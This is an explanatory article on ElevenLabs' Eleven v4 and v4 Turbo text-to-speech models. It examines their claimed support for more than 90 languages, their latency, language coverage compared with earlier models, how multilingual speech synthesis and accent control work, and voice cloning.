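# Eleven v4's support for more than 90 languages

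## What did ElevenLabs release, and what does "support" for a language mean?

Eleven v4 and Eleven v4 Turbo are text-to-speech (TTS) models, which turn written text into spoken audio. ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices and related tools, released both on 28 September 2026 and said that each supports more than 90 languages. The company first raised money in 2022 at a valuation of $9 million, and two days after the v4 launch it announced a valuation of $22 billion in *ElevenLabs reaches $22bn valuation after employee tender* (ElevenLabs, 2026). Business customers now bring in 55% of its revenue, and many of them use its voices to talk to their own customers.

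### What a TTS model does

A TTS model converts text into a sound wave. Spelling leaves out much of what a speaker needs, so the model has to fill it in. Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, gives English examples in its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. "Wound" is pronounced one way when it means an injury and another when it describes a wrapped bandage. The model has to read "Chapter XVII" as "chapter seventeen", but an email address exactly as written. It also sets the pitch, pace, stress and pauses, and speaks in a particular voice, which is either from a library or a voice clone, a synthetic copy of a real person's voice made from recordings. Modern models learn most of this from many hours of speech paired with transcripts.

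A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation, for example over the phone. *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, a post on ElevenLabs' own blog (Kim, 2026), lists the usual components. If a caller asks about a bill in Polish, one component detects that someone is speaking and another judges when the caller has finished. Speech-to-text software transcribes the question, a language model reads the transcript and writes an answer in Polish, and the TTS model speaks it. Engineers call this chain a cascade. Kim points out a practical advantage of this design, which is that every step leaves text behind, so a developer can tell whether an error came from a misheard word or a bad decision.

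In such a chain, the TTS model performs only the last step, turning text into speech. A claim about the languages it supports therefore doesn't cover recognizing the caller's speech or writing the reply.

### Two models, one language claim

*Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) presented the two models together. Mati Staniszewski is the chief executive of ElevenLabs. Customers could immediately use the models through ElevenAgents, the company's platform for building and running voice and chat agents; ElevenCreative, its tools for making content; and an API, which lets a customer's own program send text and get audio back.

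Eleven v4 is for recordings that someone will edit and publish. In the description of its Python package, ElevenLabs (2026) recommends v4 for content creation, audiobooks and voiceovers, and v4 Turbo for voice agents and other live uses. With v4, a user can describe in plain words how a line should sound, insert tags for a laugh or light rain, and have several speakers react to one another in a scene. Turbo also accepts such tags, but ElevenLabs markets it for its speed.

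ElevenLabs sells two models because a larger model sounds richer but takes longer to produce speech. *Understanding latency*, an ElevenLabs guide for developers that predates v4, calls the choice between speed and quality "a genuine tradeoff, not a technical limitation that will eventually go away". Staniszewski and Dabkowski now present Turbo as a way to have both. It may well narrow the gap, but the company still steers audiobook makers to the slower model, so some of the tradeoff presumably remains.

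ElevenLabs claims more than 90 languages for both models, though Staniszewski wrote "~100 languages" on launch day. The two figures could both be fair roundings of one number in the nineties, but the lower one is safer to use, and ElevenLabs still used "90+" for each model in the package release of 24 November. The next day's press adds no evidence. Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026), from a Turkish technology site, repeats the company's count in its headline.

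A company that runs voice agents should be able to choose the fast model without losing any languages, if both models support the same ones. Their equal totals make that likely but don't guarantee it.

### How fast Turbo is

Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that Turbo has a median inference latency of about 100 milliseconds (ms) and a median time to first speech of about 150 ms. In their chart, the other models' median times to first speech range from 262 to 814 ms.

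Inference latency is the time the model spends generating audio. It excludes the other delays ElevenLabs lists: a trip across the internet and back, typically 20 to 200 ms; a few milliseconds for the server to check and schedule the request; and the audio player's buffering to prevent stuttering, commonly 500 ms. Time to first speech runs from when the customer's program sends the text to the first spoken sound, so it includes more of the wait.

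It also includes any silence at the start of the audio. Many models begin with some, and a timer that stops at the first packet of data misses it. In Artificial Analysis's example, audio arrives after 100 ms but opens with 250 ms of silence, so the listener waits 350 ms. Counting the silence can change how models rank. Coval, a company that tests voice AI, began counting it on 3 June 2026, and its figure for Gradium, a rival of ElevenLabs, rose overnight from 171.9 to 429.6 ms, though Gradium had changed nothing (Coval and Gradium, *How a benchmark change produced a faster TTS model*, 2026).

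ElevenLabs seems to have counted silence as well, since the phrase "time to first speech" implies it and the launch chart's image file has "Latency-with-silence" in its name. If both of Turbo's medians come from similar conditions, only about 50 ms remain for the network, the server and any opening silence combined. That is plausible for a program running near one of ElevenLabs' data centers, but much less so for one far away. The company says in its guide that its servers are in North America, Europe and South East Asia, and warns that a service that feels fast in San Francisco may feel slower in South Asia.

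The chart marks Turbo as the fastest, which is true of the models it shows. Gradium (2026), in a copy of Coval's results from 8 September, before v4 came out, lists three models with medians below 150 ms: Fluxions vui (51 ms), Inworld TTS Flash 2 (75 ms) and Palabra TTS v1 (103 ms). Coval's test differs from ElevenLabs', so these figures can't be compared directly with Turbo's 150 ms, but they make it risky to read the label as "fastest on the market". Inference time and the latency measured from the listener's side can also differ widely for one product. ElevenLabs' older Flash v2.5 has an inference time of about 75 ms in the company's guide and about 100 ms in its package description, while Coval measured a listener-side latency of 185 ms.

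Staniszewski and Dabkowski add that Turbo can respond faster than the average pause between two people talking. According to Gradium, Stivers and colleagues measured that pause in 2009 at an average of 208 ms across ten languages. The comparison favors Turbo because a person also finishes listening and settles on an answer in those 208 ms, whereas Turbo's time is measured only from when the answer exists as text. A caller has to wait for the listening and answering steps too. *Mouth-to-Ear Response Latency for Conversational Voice Systems* (Nygate, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines that full wait as the time from the last sound of the caller's sentence to the first sound of the reply. *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025), from the communications company Twilio, sets a median target of 1,115 ms for it. Turbo's 150 ms would use up about 13% of that.

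None of these figures shows how speed varies across the 90 languages. ElevenLabs' headline figure is a single median, Artificial Analysis times its requests with English voices, and Coval's board covers only English. Language could affect speed because inference takes longer when the input breaks into more tokens, the small pieces in which a model processes text, and some systems split a sentence in Hindi or Amharic into more tokens than its English equivalent. A customer would have to measure whether Turbo slows down for that reason.

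### What "supports a language" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model supports a language if it accepts text in that language. A user who types a sentence in Icelandic gets audio intended to be Icelandic, rather than an error message or the words pronounced as if they were English. ElevenLabs' claim of "more than 90 languages" clearly includes at least this level of support.

Correct pronunciation is a further step, and errors are easy to miss, especially when nobody at the company buying the service speaks the language. A voice can sound pleasant and still misread a date, so Artificial Analysis scores pronunciation separately from listener preference. At least three reviewers judge nearly every clip on whether the model said the marked words correctly. The test uses one US English voice, so its scores don't measure pronunciation in other languages. Staniszewski and Dabkowski claim fluency,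 which suggests that the speech is not full of mistakes. They also report better handling of the International Phonetic Alphabet, which lets users spell out a pronunciation when the model gets a word wrong.

Support can also mean sounding like a native speaker. A model may pronounce every Italian word intelligibly and still have an American accent. In ElevenLabs's boldest claim, Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that whatever language the original speaker used, the voice can now speak "any other fluently" and with a native accent. They make no exception for the smaller languages on the list. This is the company's description of its own product, and one would want native listeners' judgments for each language before relying on it.

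Support can also mean that ready-made native voices exist, so that a company without its own voice can choose a Hungarian one recorded by a Hungarian. ElevenLabs' home page, *Free AI Voice Generator & Voice Agents Platform*, offers "17,500+ voices in 90+ languages". This could mean either that native speakers of all those languages recorded voices for the library, or that each voice can speak all of them, even if most of the speakers recorded in English. The software company Salesforce gives more detail for an older model. Its *ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 Voices* lists each voice with the locales it supports, a locale being a language as used in a particular region, such as Portuguese in Brazil.

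In the strongest sense, "support" for a language means that the maker commits to a level of quality that customers can check and hold it to, such as a maximum error rate in that language. The phrase "support more than 90 languages" does not include such a commitment. The words "fluently" and "native" describe quality but don't set a threshold for it.

ElevenLabs claims that Eleven v4 accepts text in every supported language and speaks it fluently with a native accent. Its wording is ambiguous about native voices, and it doesn't commit to any measured standard. It is safest to read "supported language" literally, as a language that ElevenLabs lists as one the model can speak.

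### Language, dialect and accent

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own words and grammar. Whether something counts as a dialect or a separate language depends partly on politics and history. Serbian and Croatian are considered two languages, although their speakers understand each other easily. A Moroccan and an Iraqi both speak what is called Arabic but may struggle to follow each other's everyday speech.

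The number of languages a model supports depends on how varieties are grouped. ElevenLabs' help page *What models do you offer and what is the difference between them?*, which predates v4, has one entry each for Arabic, Chinese and Portuguese under an earlier model. The Chinese entry has the code CMN, which means Mandarin only and excludes Cantonese, while the code for Arabic, ARA, covers all its varieties. A bank in Cairo or Casablanca couldn't learn from the Arabic entry how the voice sounds to its customers.

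A promise of a native accent has the same problem, because natives of Lisbon and São Paulo sound quite different. A TTS model can fix the accent, but dialect is largely a matter of which words are used. One of v4's example tags is for an angry line in a French accent, which changes the sound but not the words. If the language model in a voice agent writes "autocarro", the word for a bus in Portugal, a flawless Brazilian accent won't change it to the Brazilian "ônibus". Staniszewski and Dabkowski rightly observe that people address an elderly stranger differently in Japan and in Italy, but much of Japanese politeness lies in the choice of verb forms, which are already in the text the TTS model receives.

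### Lower-resource languages

A lower-resource language has little recorded speech and text available for training, however many people speak it. For example, tens of millions of people speak Hausa in Nigeria, Niger and the countries around them, a number in the same range as Italian's, but developers have far less transcribed Hausa speech to train on. Hausa was on ElevenLabs' list before v4. BeyondWords, a company that turns articles into audio, names it among the languages of the previous model, Eleven v3.

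Hausa also shows why the recordings matter. It is a tonal language, so the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word, and it distinguishes long vowels from short ones. Its standard spelling marks neither tone nor vowel length, so a model has to infer both from context, and it can learn to do so only from examples of people speaking.

A model can also have ample training data for a language but very little for some of the ways people speak it. Broadcasters have produced a great deal of formal Standard Arabic, much of it read from scripts, but transcribed recordings of everyday Moroccan Arabic are much scarcer.

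## Which languages does v4 add?

Eleven v4 supports at least 17 more languages than its predecessor, Eleven v3, but the names of the new ones are unconfirmed. Staniszewski and Dabkowski give only a total in their passage on languages, and the first two audio samples below it are in Catalan and Spanish, which v3 already supported. In November 2026, the front page of the ElevenLabs developer documentation also gave a total ("90+") and referred readers to a separate models reference for full specifications. Customers who need a particular language can check for it there before planning around it.

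The language list for Scribe v2, one of ElevenLabs' speech-to-text models, doesn't show which languages v4 adds. ElevenLabs gives "90+" as the coverage of both models, but the two lists may contain different languages, and a model that can transcribe a language can't necessarily generate speech in it.

The two v4 models support the same languages. ElevenLabs writes in its documentation that v4 Turbo "covers the same languages in real time".

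### The 74 languages of Eleven v3

The best baseline for v4 is the v3 language list, which ElevenLabs published in full. It has 74 entries, and BeyondWords gives the same total. The table groups them by language family and separates the 32 that Flash v2.5, the company's older fast model, also supports from the 42 that v3 added.

| Family or group | Also in Flash v2.5 | New with v3 |
|---|---|---|
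| Germanic | Danish, Dutch, English, German, Norwegian, Swedish | Afrikaans, Icelandic, Luxembourgish |
| Romance | French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish | Catalan, Galician |
| Slavic | Bulgarian, Croatian, Czech, Polish, Russian, Slovak, Ukrainian | Belarusian, Bosnian, Macedonian, Serbian, Slovenian |
| Baltic, Celtic, Greek and Armenian | Greek | Armenian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Welsh |
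| Indo-Aryan | Hindi | Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Nepali, Punjabi, Sindhi, Urdu |
| Iranian | None | Pashto, Persian |
| Dravidian | Tamil | Kannada, Malayalam, Telugu |
| Uralic | Finnish, Hungarian | Estonian |
| Turkic | Turkish | Azerbaijani, Kazakh, Kyrgyz |
| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic | Hausa, Hebrew, Somali |
| Bantu | None | Chichewa, Lingala, Swahili |
| Austronesian | Filipino, Indonesian, Malay | Cebuano, Javanese |
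| Other families | Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Vietnamese | Georgian, Thai |

Before v4, ElevenLabs already supported many of the languages a multinational company would want. Flash v2.5 supports 18 of the European Union's 24 official languages. With v3, ElevenLabs added Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian, leaving only Maltese unsupported.

The change was larger for India, whose constitution lists 22 languages. Flash v2.5 supports two of them, Hindi and Tamil, while v3 supports 13. Flash supports no languages that originated south of the Sahara, while v3 supports six: Afrikaans, Chichewa, Hausa, Lingala, Somali and Swahili.

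### Large languages missing from the v3 list

The v3 list still omits Amharic, Bhojpuri, Burmese, Cantonese, Igbo, Odia, Oromo, Sundanese, Uzbek and Yoruba, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. But it includes Icelandic and Luxembourgish, which have fewer than a million speakers each. The supply of good recordings and the number of paying customers probably matter more than the number of speakers in deciding which languages are included.

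A Nigerian bank using v3 could greet callers in Hausa but not in Yoruba or Igbo, the country's two other largest languages. In Ethiopia, v3 could serve Somali speakers, but not the much larger groups who speak Amharic or Oromo. Of South Africa's eleven official spoken languages, v3 covers only English and Afrikaans, leaving out Zulu and Xhosa.

Southeast Asia has better coverage, with Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Malay and Filipino on the list, but not Burmese, Khmer or Lao. In Central Asia, v3 supports Kazakh and Kyrgyz but not Uzbek, which has more speakers than either.

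v4 adds at least 17 languages, which could include many of these missing languages or hardly any. Until its list is confirmed, a company should treat support for each of them, including Cantonese, as uncertain. If v4 still supports only Mandarin for Chinese, a Hong Kong retailer could send it Chinese text and get fluent Mandarin instead of Cantonese.

### How the count grew

ElevenLabs launched in January 2023 with a model that generated speech only in English. The number of supported languages has grown unevenly since then, with the largest increase in v3.

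| Model | Languages | Gain over the longest earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual v1 | 8 | 7 |
| Multilingual v2 | 28 at launch, later 29 | 20, later 21 |
| Turbo v2.5 and Flash v2.5 | 32 | 3 |
| Eleven v3 | 74 | 42 |
| Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo | More than 90 | At least 17 |

ElevenLabs announced its second model in *Eleven Multilingual v1*, while its platform was still in beta (public testing). Training on speech in several languages extended the English model's abilities to French, German, Hindi, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish.

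Multilingual v2 followed with 28 languages, and ElevenLabs announced the end of its beta at the same time. Gilbane's *ElevenLabs releases Eleven Multilingual v2* (2023), a trade-news item, dates the launch to August 2023, so Multilingual v1 must have come out earlier. Some reposts of the two announcements are dated March 2026, which can't be right. ElevenLabs scheduled Multilingual v1 for removal on 9 July 2026, which would be very unlikely only four months after the model's release.

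ElevenLabs added Vietnamese, Hungarian and Norwegian in Turbo v2.5, and said in *Introducing Turbo v2.5* that it was bringing fast conversational AI to "nearly 80% of the world". That share is plausible only if it includes people who speak one of the model's 32 languages as a second language. Someone in Dhaka who speaks Bengali at home and some English at work would presumably be counted, though they might much prefer to discuss a disputed bill in Bengali.

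The claim also suggests why adding languages can bring in fewer new people than the longer list implies. If 32 languages reach four-fifths of the world, the 42 that v3 added and the 17 or more in v4 can together add at most the remaining fifth. Their main benefit is then to let people who could already get by in a supported language use the one they know best. The number of languages doesn't measure that benefit, which matters a good deal in a phone call about money or health.

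Eleven v4 supports at least 17 more languages than v3, because "more than 90" means at least 91 and v3 supports 74. If v4's total is in the nineties, the gain is at most 25. ElevenLabs rounds v3's 74 down to "70+" in its documentation, so v4's "90+" could easily stand for 94 or 95.

These figures are net gains. If ElevenLabs had dropped two languages between v3 and v4, it would have needed at least 19 new ones to reach 91. It probably didn't drop any, since all eight languages of Multilingual v1 are on the Multilingual v2 list, all 29 of those are on the Flash v2.5 list, and all 32 of those are on the v3 list. A company that relies on v3 for a small language should still check that v4 has it before switching.

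### How much voice agents gained

v4 Turbo supports at least 59 more languages than Flash v2.5, which supports 32. That difference would have been the gain for voice agents when v3 was new, but it no longer is. Back then, ElevenLabs warned developers that v3 was "not made for real-time applications" and advised them to generate several versions of a line and let the user choose the best. That isn't possible during a phone call, so agents had to stay with the older models and their 32 languages.

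ElevenLabs later closed most of that gap with Eleven v3 Conversational, a real-time version of v3. Its documentation lists "70+" languages and a median inference latency of about 165 ms for the model. ElevenLabs was already advertising agents "powered by V3" in an overview published before v4. If v3 Conversational supports the same 74 languages as v3, switching an agent to v4 Turbo adds at least 17 languages and cuts the median latency to about 100 ms.

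A company therefore gains 59 languages only if it moves straight from Flash v2.5 to v4 Turbo, and most of those languages, including Thai, Bengali and Swahili, were already available for its agents before v4.

Only two models support the 90+ languages, so customers who choose another for its price or stability get fewer. Flash v2.5 is still available through the API at half the price per character. It may still be the sensible choice for a company with callers in Spain, Poland and Japan, since it covers all three languages at about the same median latency as v4 Turbo, but it doesn't support Thai or Swahili. ElevenLabs also still recommends Multilingual v2 for the most stable speech in long recordings, and that model supports only 29 languages.

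The difference can matter even after a company has chosen a model with broad coverage. In November 2026, ElevenLabs changed what happens when v3 Conversational fails during a call. The agent now switches to v4 Turbo, then to v4, and then to Flash. This is meant to stop the voice from changing mid-call, and the first two steps should also preserve the language, provided that v4 kept all of v3's languages. But if a call in Swahili reached Flash, the agent would be using a model that doesn't list that language. This should be rare, because v4 Turbo and v4 would both have to fail first, but a company with many callers in languages Flash doesn't list may want to test it.

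### What counts as one language

ElevenLabs counts languages, not regional varieties. In ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech*, a documentation page that predates v4, the list for Multilingual v2 names regions beside five of the 29 languages:

- English: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada
- French: France and Canada
- Portuguese: Brazil and Portugal
- Spanish: Spain and Mexico
- Arabic: Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

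Counting each of those regional varieties separately would turn 29 languages into 36 without any change to the model. The Arabic entry names two neighboring Gulf countries but not Egypt or any country in the Maghreb. The v3 list names no regions. ElevenLabs advises users of the older models to choose a voice whose accent matches the target region, so a company that wants its agent to sound Mexican has to find a Mexican voice.

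Elsewhere, the company's method raises the count. The v3 list has separate entries for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, which are mutually intelligible, and for Hindi and Urdu, which are very close in everyday speech but have different scripts and formal vocabulary. Counting each group as one language would reduce v3's total from 74 to 71. The international standard for language codes also lists them separately, and a customer in Karachi needs a model that can read Urdu script, so ElevenLabs isn't inflating its figure.

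A single entry can also cover a language written in more than one script. Most Punjabi writers in India use the Gurmukhi script, while those in Pakistan use a form of the Arabic script. The v3 list has one entry for Punjabi and doesn't specify which script the model reads, so a company in Lahore would have to test whether the model can read the Arabic one.

This way of counting also makes the rise from 74 to more than 90 a limited measure of improvement. Listing Cantonese separately would add one to the total, but much better Egyptian Arabic would add nothing, even though it might matter to more callers than several of the new languages combined.

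Rival speech services count languages in different ways, so their totals are hard to compare with ElevenLabs'. Adobe's *Supported languages in Generate Speech*, updated in November 2025, has a row for each locale, with three for Spanish and two each for English and French. Those seven rows would be three languages on ElevenLabs' list. Google Cloud's documentation lists individual voices by language code, so a reader would have to count the distinct languages to get a comparable total. Deepgram, which sells speech models to developers, announces its additions by language. Its *Aura-2 TTS Language Expansion* (2025) announced Dutch, German, French, Italian and Japanese for the Aura-2 model, which already supported Spanish. That list is far shorter than v3's or v4's, but it dates from December 2025 and covers one model. According to Deepgram's *Self-hosted changelog* (2026), the company was also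 selling a second TTS model, Flux, by November 2026.

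## How can one model make one voice speak so many languages?

ElevenLabs has disclosed little about how Eleven v4 works. Staniszewski and Dabkowski mention an entirely new architecture, which v4 Turbo shares, and a new method for capturing a speaker's identity, but they explain neither. The company's user guide *Best practices* says v4 learned to generate sound effects as well as speech, so a single model can produce both a Tamil sentence and the sound of rain behind it. Another guide, *Text to Dialogue*, warns that the same text can come out differently each time, which suggests that the model picks its sounds partly at random, much as language models pick words.

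Researchers have published the designs of many other multilingual TTS models, and the recent designs have much in common. They are the best available guide to how v4 works, though its design may differ.

### From text to sound

A TTS system usually begins with normalization, which turns digits, dates, symbols and abbreviations into the words a person would say. For example, a supplier's voice agent might have to tell one customer in Spanish and another in German, "You have 21 invoices."

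| Stage | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Text received | Tiene 21 facturas. | Sie haben 21 Rechnungen. |
| After normalization | Tiene veintiuna facturas. | Sie haben einundzwanzig Rechnungen. |
| One possible split into units | Tie-ne ve-inti-una fac-turas | Sie hab-en ein-und-zwanzig Rech-nungen |
| Target pronunciation | ˈtjene beinˈtjuna fakˈtuɾas | ziː ˈhaːbn̩ ˈaɪnʊntˌtsvantsɪç ˈʁɛçnʊŋən |

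Rules for reading English numbers aloud would not work for Spanish or German. In Spanish, 21 has to agree with the gender of the noun, so it is "veintiuna" before "facturas" (invoices) but "veintiún" before "mensajes" (messages). In German, 21 is "einundzwanzig" before either noun, but the units come before the tens, so the word literally means "one-and-twenty".

Next, the system splits the text into units. Some systems use phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, which they find by looking up words in a pronunciation dictionary. That takes a dictionary for every language, so models that cover many languages often work from letters or short pieces of words instead, and learn from recordings how each language pronounces them. Such a model goes straight from these pieces to the sound, without writing out the bottom row of the table.

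A text-to-speech (TTS) model usually predicts a compressed form of speech instead of the sound wave itself, because raw audio is bulky. At 24,000 measurements a second, a two-second Spanish sentence takes 48,000 numbers. Developers therefore train a codec, a separate network that compresses speech into a short series of codes and turns them back into speech. If the codec uses 25 steps a second and eight codes per step, the TTS model predicts only 400 codes for that sentence.

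In one common design, the model predicts the audio codes in order. At step t it estimates p(cₜ | c₁ … cₜ₋₁, text, speaker), the probability of each possible code given the codes so far, the text, and a representation of the speaker. That representation is a list of numbers computed from a recording of the person's voice. Other designs start from random noise and refine the whole clip over several passes. Either way, this stage determines pronunciation, pitch, rhythm and accent. A German model has to make the "a" in "haben" long and the one in "zwanzig" short, although the spelling marks neither, and it may end "zwanzig" with a soft "ch" or, as many Austrians do, with a "k".

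Finally, the codec's decoder turns the codes into a sound wave. This step is much the same for every language, because the decoder works only with sound, not text.

### Why scarce recordings lower quality

The same network handles all the languages, so training on one can improve another. After training on many thousands of hours of Spanish and Portuguese, a model can produce nearly all the sounds of Galician, and the spelling is so similar that it can learn the differences from a modest number of Galician recordings. Developers can therefore offer a language with too few recordings to train a model from scratch.

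Developers also have to keep languages with a lot of training audio from dominating those with little. Suppose the audio contains 100,000 hours of English and 100 hours of Galician. If the model trains on them in proportion, only 0.1% of its training is in Galician. A common remedy is to weight each language by its hours raised to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, the weights are about 316 and 10, and Galician's share rises to 3%. The model then repeats each Galician hour about 32 times as often as each English hour. Some repetition helps, but it adds no new speakers or words, and too much makes the model copy its few Galician speakers instead of learning Galician in general.

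Data from related languages doesn't help a model learn sounds that those languages lack. The Welsh "ll" in "Llanelli" is a hissing kind of "l" that doesn't exist in standard English, French or Spanish. Zulu and Xhosa have click consonants, which are rare outside southern Africa. When a model has too few examples of such a sound, it tends to produce the nearest common one, for example by pronouncing "Llanelli" as "Lanelli".

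Tone causes more trouble, because it affects nearly every word. Yoruba is tonal, like Hausa, and people often leave out its tone marks when they type. Training on Mandarin can teach a model how to control pitch within a syllable, but not which pitch a particular Yoruba word needs.

Hebrew, Arabic, Persian and Urdu normally leave short vowels out of their spelling. The same three Hebrew letters can be read as "sefer" (book) or "sapar" (barber), and only the rest of the sentence shows which is right. Persian uses nearly the same script as Arabic, but a model that has learned to fill in Arabic vowels still has to learn the Persian ones from Persian recordings.

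Inconsistent spelling is a problem too, since it splits the little data there is among different versions of the same word. Many Moroccans type everyday Arabic in Latin letters and use digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. They may write "please" as "3afak", among other spellings, and a normalizer that isn't prepared for this could read the "3" as "three".

Generating a clip again doesn't reliably fix such errors. ElevenLabs found in its internal benchmarks that a new attempt solves roughly half of quality problems, and it attributes most of the rest to poor training data, which could mean the data for the whole model or for one voice. A second attempt can help if the error was due to chance, but not if the model never learned the word.

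### Separating a voice from its accent

A voice that speaks a new language should keep the qualities that make the speaker recognizable, such as timbre (the color of the voice) and pitch range, but drop the accent. Recordings rarely separate the two. Every clip of a man from Ohio contains both his timbre and his American vowels, so the clips don't show how he would sound if he had grown up in Madrid. Recordings of fluent bilinguals would help, but there are far fewer of them.

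Researchers have found several ways around this problem. They can supply the language as a separate label, so that the speaker representation doesn't have to include it. They can also train the network that computes this representation to remove clues to the speaker's language, using a second network to check whether any remain. They can create the missing examples by taking a native Spanish recording and converting only its timbre to that of the man from Ohio. Later in training, developers can have people or software compare several versions of a sentence, then train the model to favor those with the better accent. ElevenLabs' new method for capturing identity may or may not use any of these techniques.

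If the separation is incomplete, the text pulls the speech toward Spanish while the speaker representation pulls it toward American English. The result is sometimes a steady foreign accent and sometimes accent drift, in which the voice starts out sounding like a native speaker's and then slides back into an American accent. Models that work from left to right are especially prone to drift because they take their own earlier output as input, so one American "r" in a Spanish sentence makes the next one more likely. Drift should therefore be a bigger problem in an audiobook chapter than in a phone agent's replies, which usually last only a few seconds each.

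Staniszewski and Dabkowski promise that a v4 voice has a native accent and "no longer drifts back toward its source accent" within a generation. When ElevenLabs launched Multilingual v2 in 2023, it instead advertised that a voice kept its original accent in all 28 languages. A film studio dubbing a French star into English might still want her to sound French, but a bank would rarely want its Polish agent to sound American.

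### The complaints about English accents

Before v4, Deepgram complained that ElevenLabs' default voices carried English pronunciation into other languages. In its examples, a Spanish voice reads "11" as "eleven" instead of the Spanish "once", and says "radio" with English sounds. It also cites a user's report of Dutch voices with strong English accents. Deepgram competes with ElevenLabs and promotes its own products in the same article, so it has an incentive to emphasize these failures.

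ElevenLabs, however, confirms the main point in *Why does my voice change accent or language?*, a help page that predates v4. The company warns there that a voice may keep its native accent in another language or drift between accents. Deepgram also quotes a troubleshooting page in which ElevenLabs blames training data with "a strong English phonetic bias".

Deepgram's two Spanish examples probably have different causes. Reading "11" as "eleven" is most likely a normalization error, in which the system converted the number to an English word before generating any audio. With "radio", the system mispronounced the correct word. A customer might fix the number error by specifying the language, but would probably need a different voice or model to fix the pronunciation.

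Some customers have had the reverse problem of losing an accent they wanted to keep. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, tells its users that ElevenLabs' instant clones can't always preserve a non-native English speaker's accent. Son, in *Why is my accent not being captured in my voice clone?*, gives the same warning to users of AI Studios, another avatar maker. He blames accent data that cover only US, UK, Australian and Canadian English. ElevenLabs lists those same four regions beside English for Multilingual v2, so Son may have inferred the cause from that list.

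Both problems could arise because the model falls back on the speech it has learned best, which makes a Dutch sentence sound English and a Dutch person's English sound American. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, used surveys and interviews to evaluate ElevenLabs and Speechify, another voice service, and found that performance also differed across five regional accents of English.

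This evidence all comes from models older than v4, so it shows the problem was real but not whether ElevenLabs has fixed it. Evidence for a fix comes mainly from the company's own description and samples. Twilio's *Picking a voice* repeats that v4 speaks more than 90 languages "with native accents", but Twilio offers ElevenLabs' voices to its own customers and reports no test of them. The Catalan sample in the launch post is a literary sentence about walking through life with one's eyes on the horizon. It contains no numbers, acronyms or foreign names, where English had tended to slip in. A buyer could learn more from a sentence such as "Your BMW will be ready at 11."

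### What users can control

The simplest control is the language code. ElevenLabs' models normally detect the language from the text, which is hard when the text is just "21". ElevenLabs' *How do I select the language and accent?*, also from before v4, recommends setting a code for such short or ambiguous input so that the normalizer applies the right rules. All of ElevenLabs' TTS models have accepted these codes since September 2025, when the company also enabled normalization for v3, Flash and Turbo.

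The help page specifies two-letter ISO 639-1 codes. The standard has no code for Cebuano, which is on the v3 list, or for Cantonese, and its code for Portuguese doesn't distinguish Brazilian from European Portuguese. Developers who need one of these would need to check what the API accepts. In the models that the page covers, the accent came from the voice, not the language code.

Even with the right language, a small model can misread a number. According to ElevenLabs, Multilingual v2 reads "$1,000,000" correctly, but the smaller Flash v2.5 reads it as "one thousand thousand dollars". The company suggests having the language model write numbers out as words before they reach the TTS model. This is probably the safest approach for a multilingual voice agent, because the language model has the whole sentence and can choose between "veintiún" and "veintiuna", the masculine and feminine forms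 of 21 in Spanish. It also needs the country, because "01/02/2023" means 2 January in the United States and 1 February in most of Europe.

ElevenLabs' guide also offers sample code for this, but it works only for English. It turns "€1000" into "one thousand euros", so a developer who copied it into a Spanish agent would create the same error that Deepgram complained about. AprovanLabs' copy of the ElevenLabs API reference lists a separate setting for language-specific normalization, but this setting supports only Japanese and can make requests much slower.

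For names and technical terms, users can write the pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA). v4 reads anything between forward slashes as IPA, and ElevenLabs recommends marking the stress in longer words. This takes some care, as the guide's own example marks the stress in "glucose" on the second syllable, although English speakers stress the first. IPA can also represent tone and vowel length, so a Hausa speaker might be able to use it to supply what ordinary spelling leaves out. A company would have to test whether v4 follows those marks.

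ElevenLabs cautions that IPA results vary with the voice and the phrase, so the developer of a live agent should test important names beforehand with the voice that callers will hear. Some of its tools also accept a pronunciation dictionary, a file of replacements applied wherever a word appears. An entry might replace "UN" with "United Nations", or respell the surname "Claughton" as "Cloffton".

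Users can request an accent with a tag such as "[strong French accent]", but ElevenLabs classes this tag as experimental and warns that such tags may work less consistently with some voices. Choosing a native voice, as the company advised for its older models, is more reliable. The choice of voice should matter less if v4 works as advertised, but a native voice is still the safer option for any language that nobody in the company speaks.

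Developers who don't choose a voice may get one that suits the language poorly. On Twilio's service, many languages have their own default voice, but Bulgarian and Russian share one. Languages with no listed default, such as Norwegian and Greek, get the US English voice. Twilio also uses Flash v2.5, one of the older models whose accents prompted the complaints, unless the developer selects another model.

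### Cloning a voice for v4

An instant clone requires no new training. The system computes a speaker representation from a short recording and gives it to the model along with the text. Webrazzi and Rakt's *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes* (2026) both report that v4 can clone a voice from 10 seconds of audio. According to the video software company invideo, an instant clone needed one to two minutes before v4.

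A ten-second clip of speech contains perhaps 100 to 150 sounds. If the speaker is English, none of them is likely to be the rolled "r" of the Spanish "perro" (dog). The model has to fill that gap using what it learned from other people with similar voices. The clip also captures only one mood and one pace, so a company with a longer clean recording could try that as well.

For a professional clone, ElevenLabs fine-tunes the model on a much larger set of recordings of one person. According to invideo, this required at least 30 minutes of audio before v4. BeyondWords says professional clones closely capture the speaker's accent and delivery, while instant clones may not match the accent perfectly. But BeyondWords lists instant clones for 74 languages and professional clones for only 32, the same ones Flash v2.5 supports. ElevenLabs acknowledges that it never fully optimized professional clones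 for v3 and recommends v4 for them.

Professional clones became available on v4 in stages. Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's changelog, dates fine-tuning for all customers to 2 November, five weeks after the launch. Fine-tuning covers both v4 and v4 Turbo, and customers can train their existing clones for the new models. A company that wants a professional clone in a language outside the older 32, such as Swahili, should confirm that v4 offers professional cloning in that language before booking a studio.

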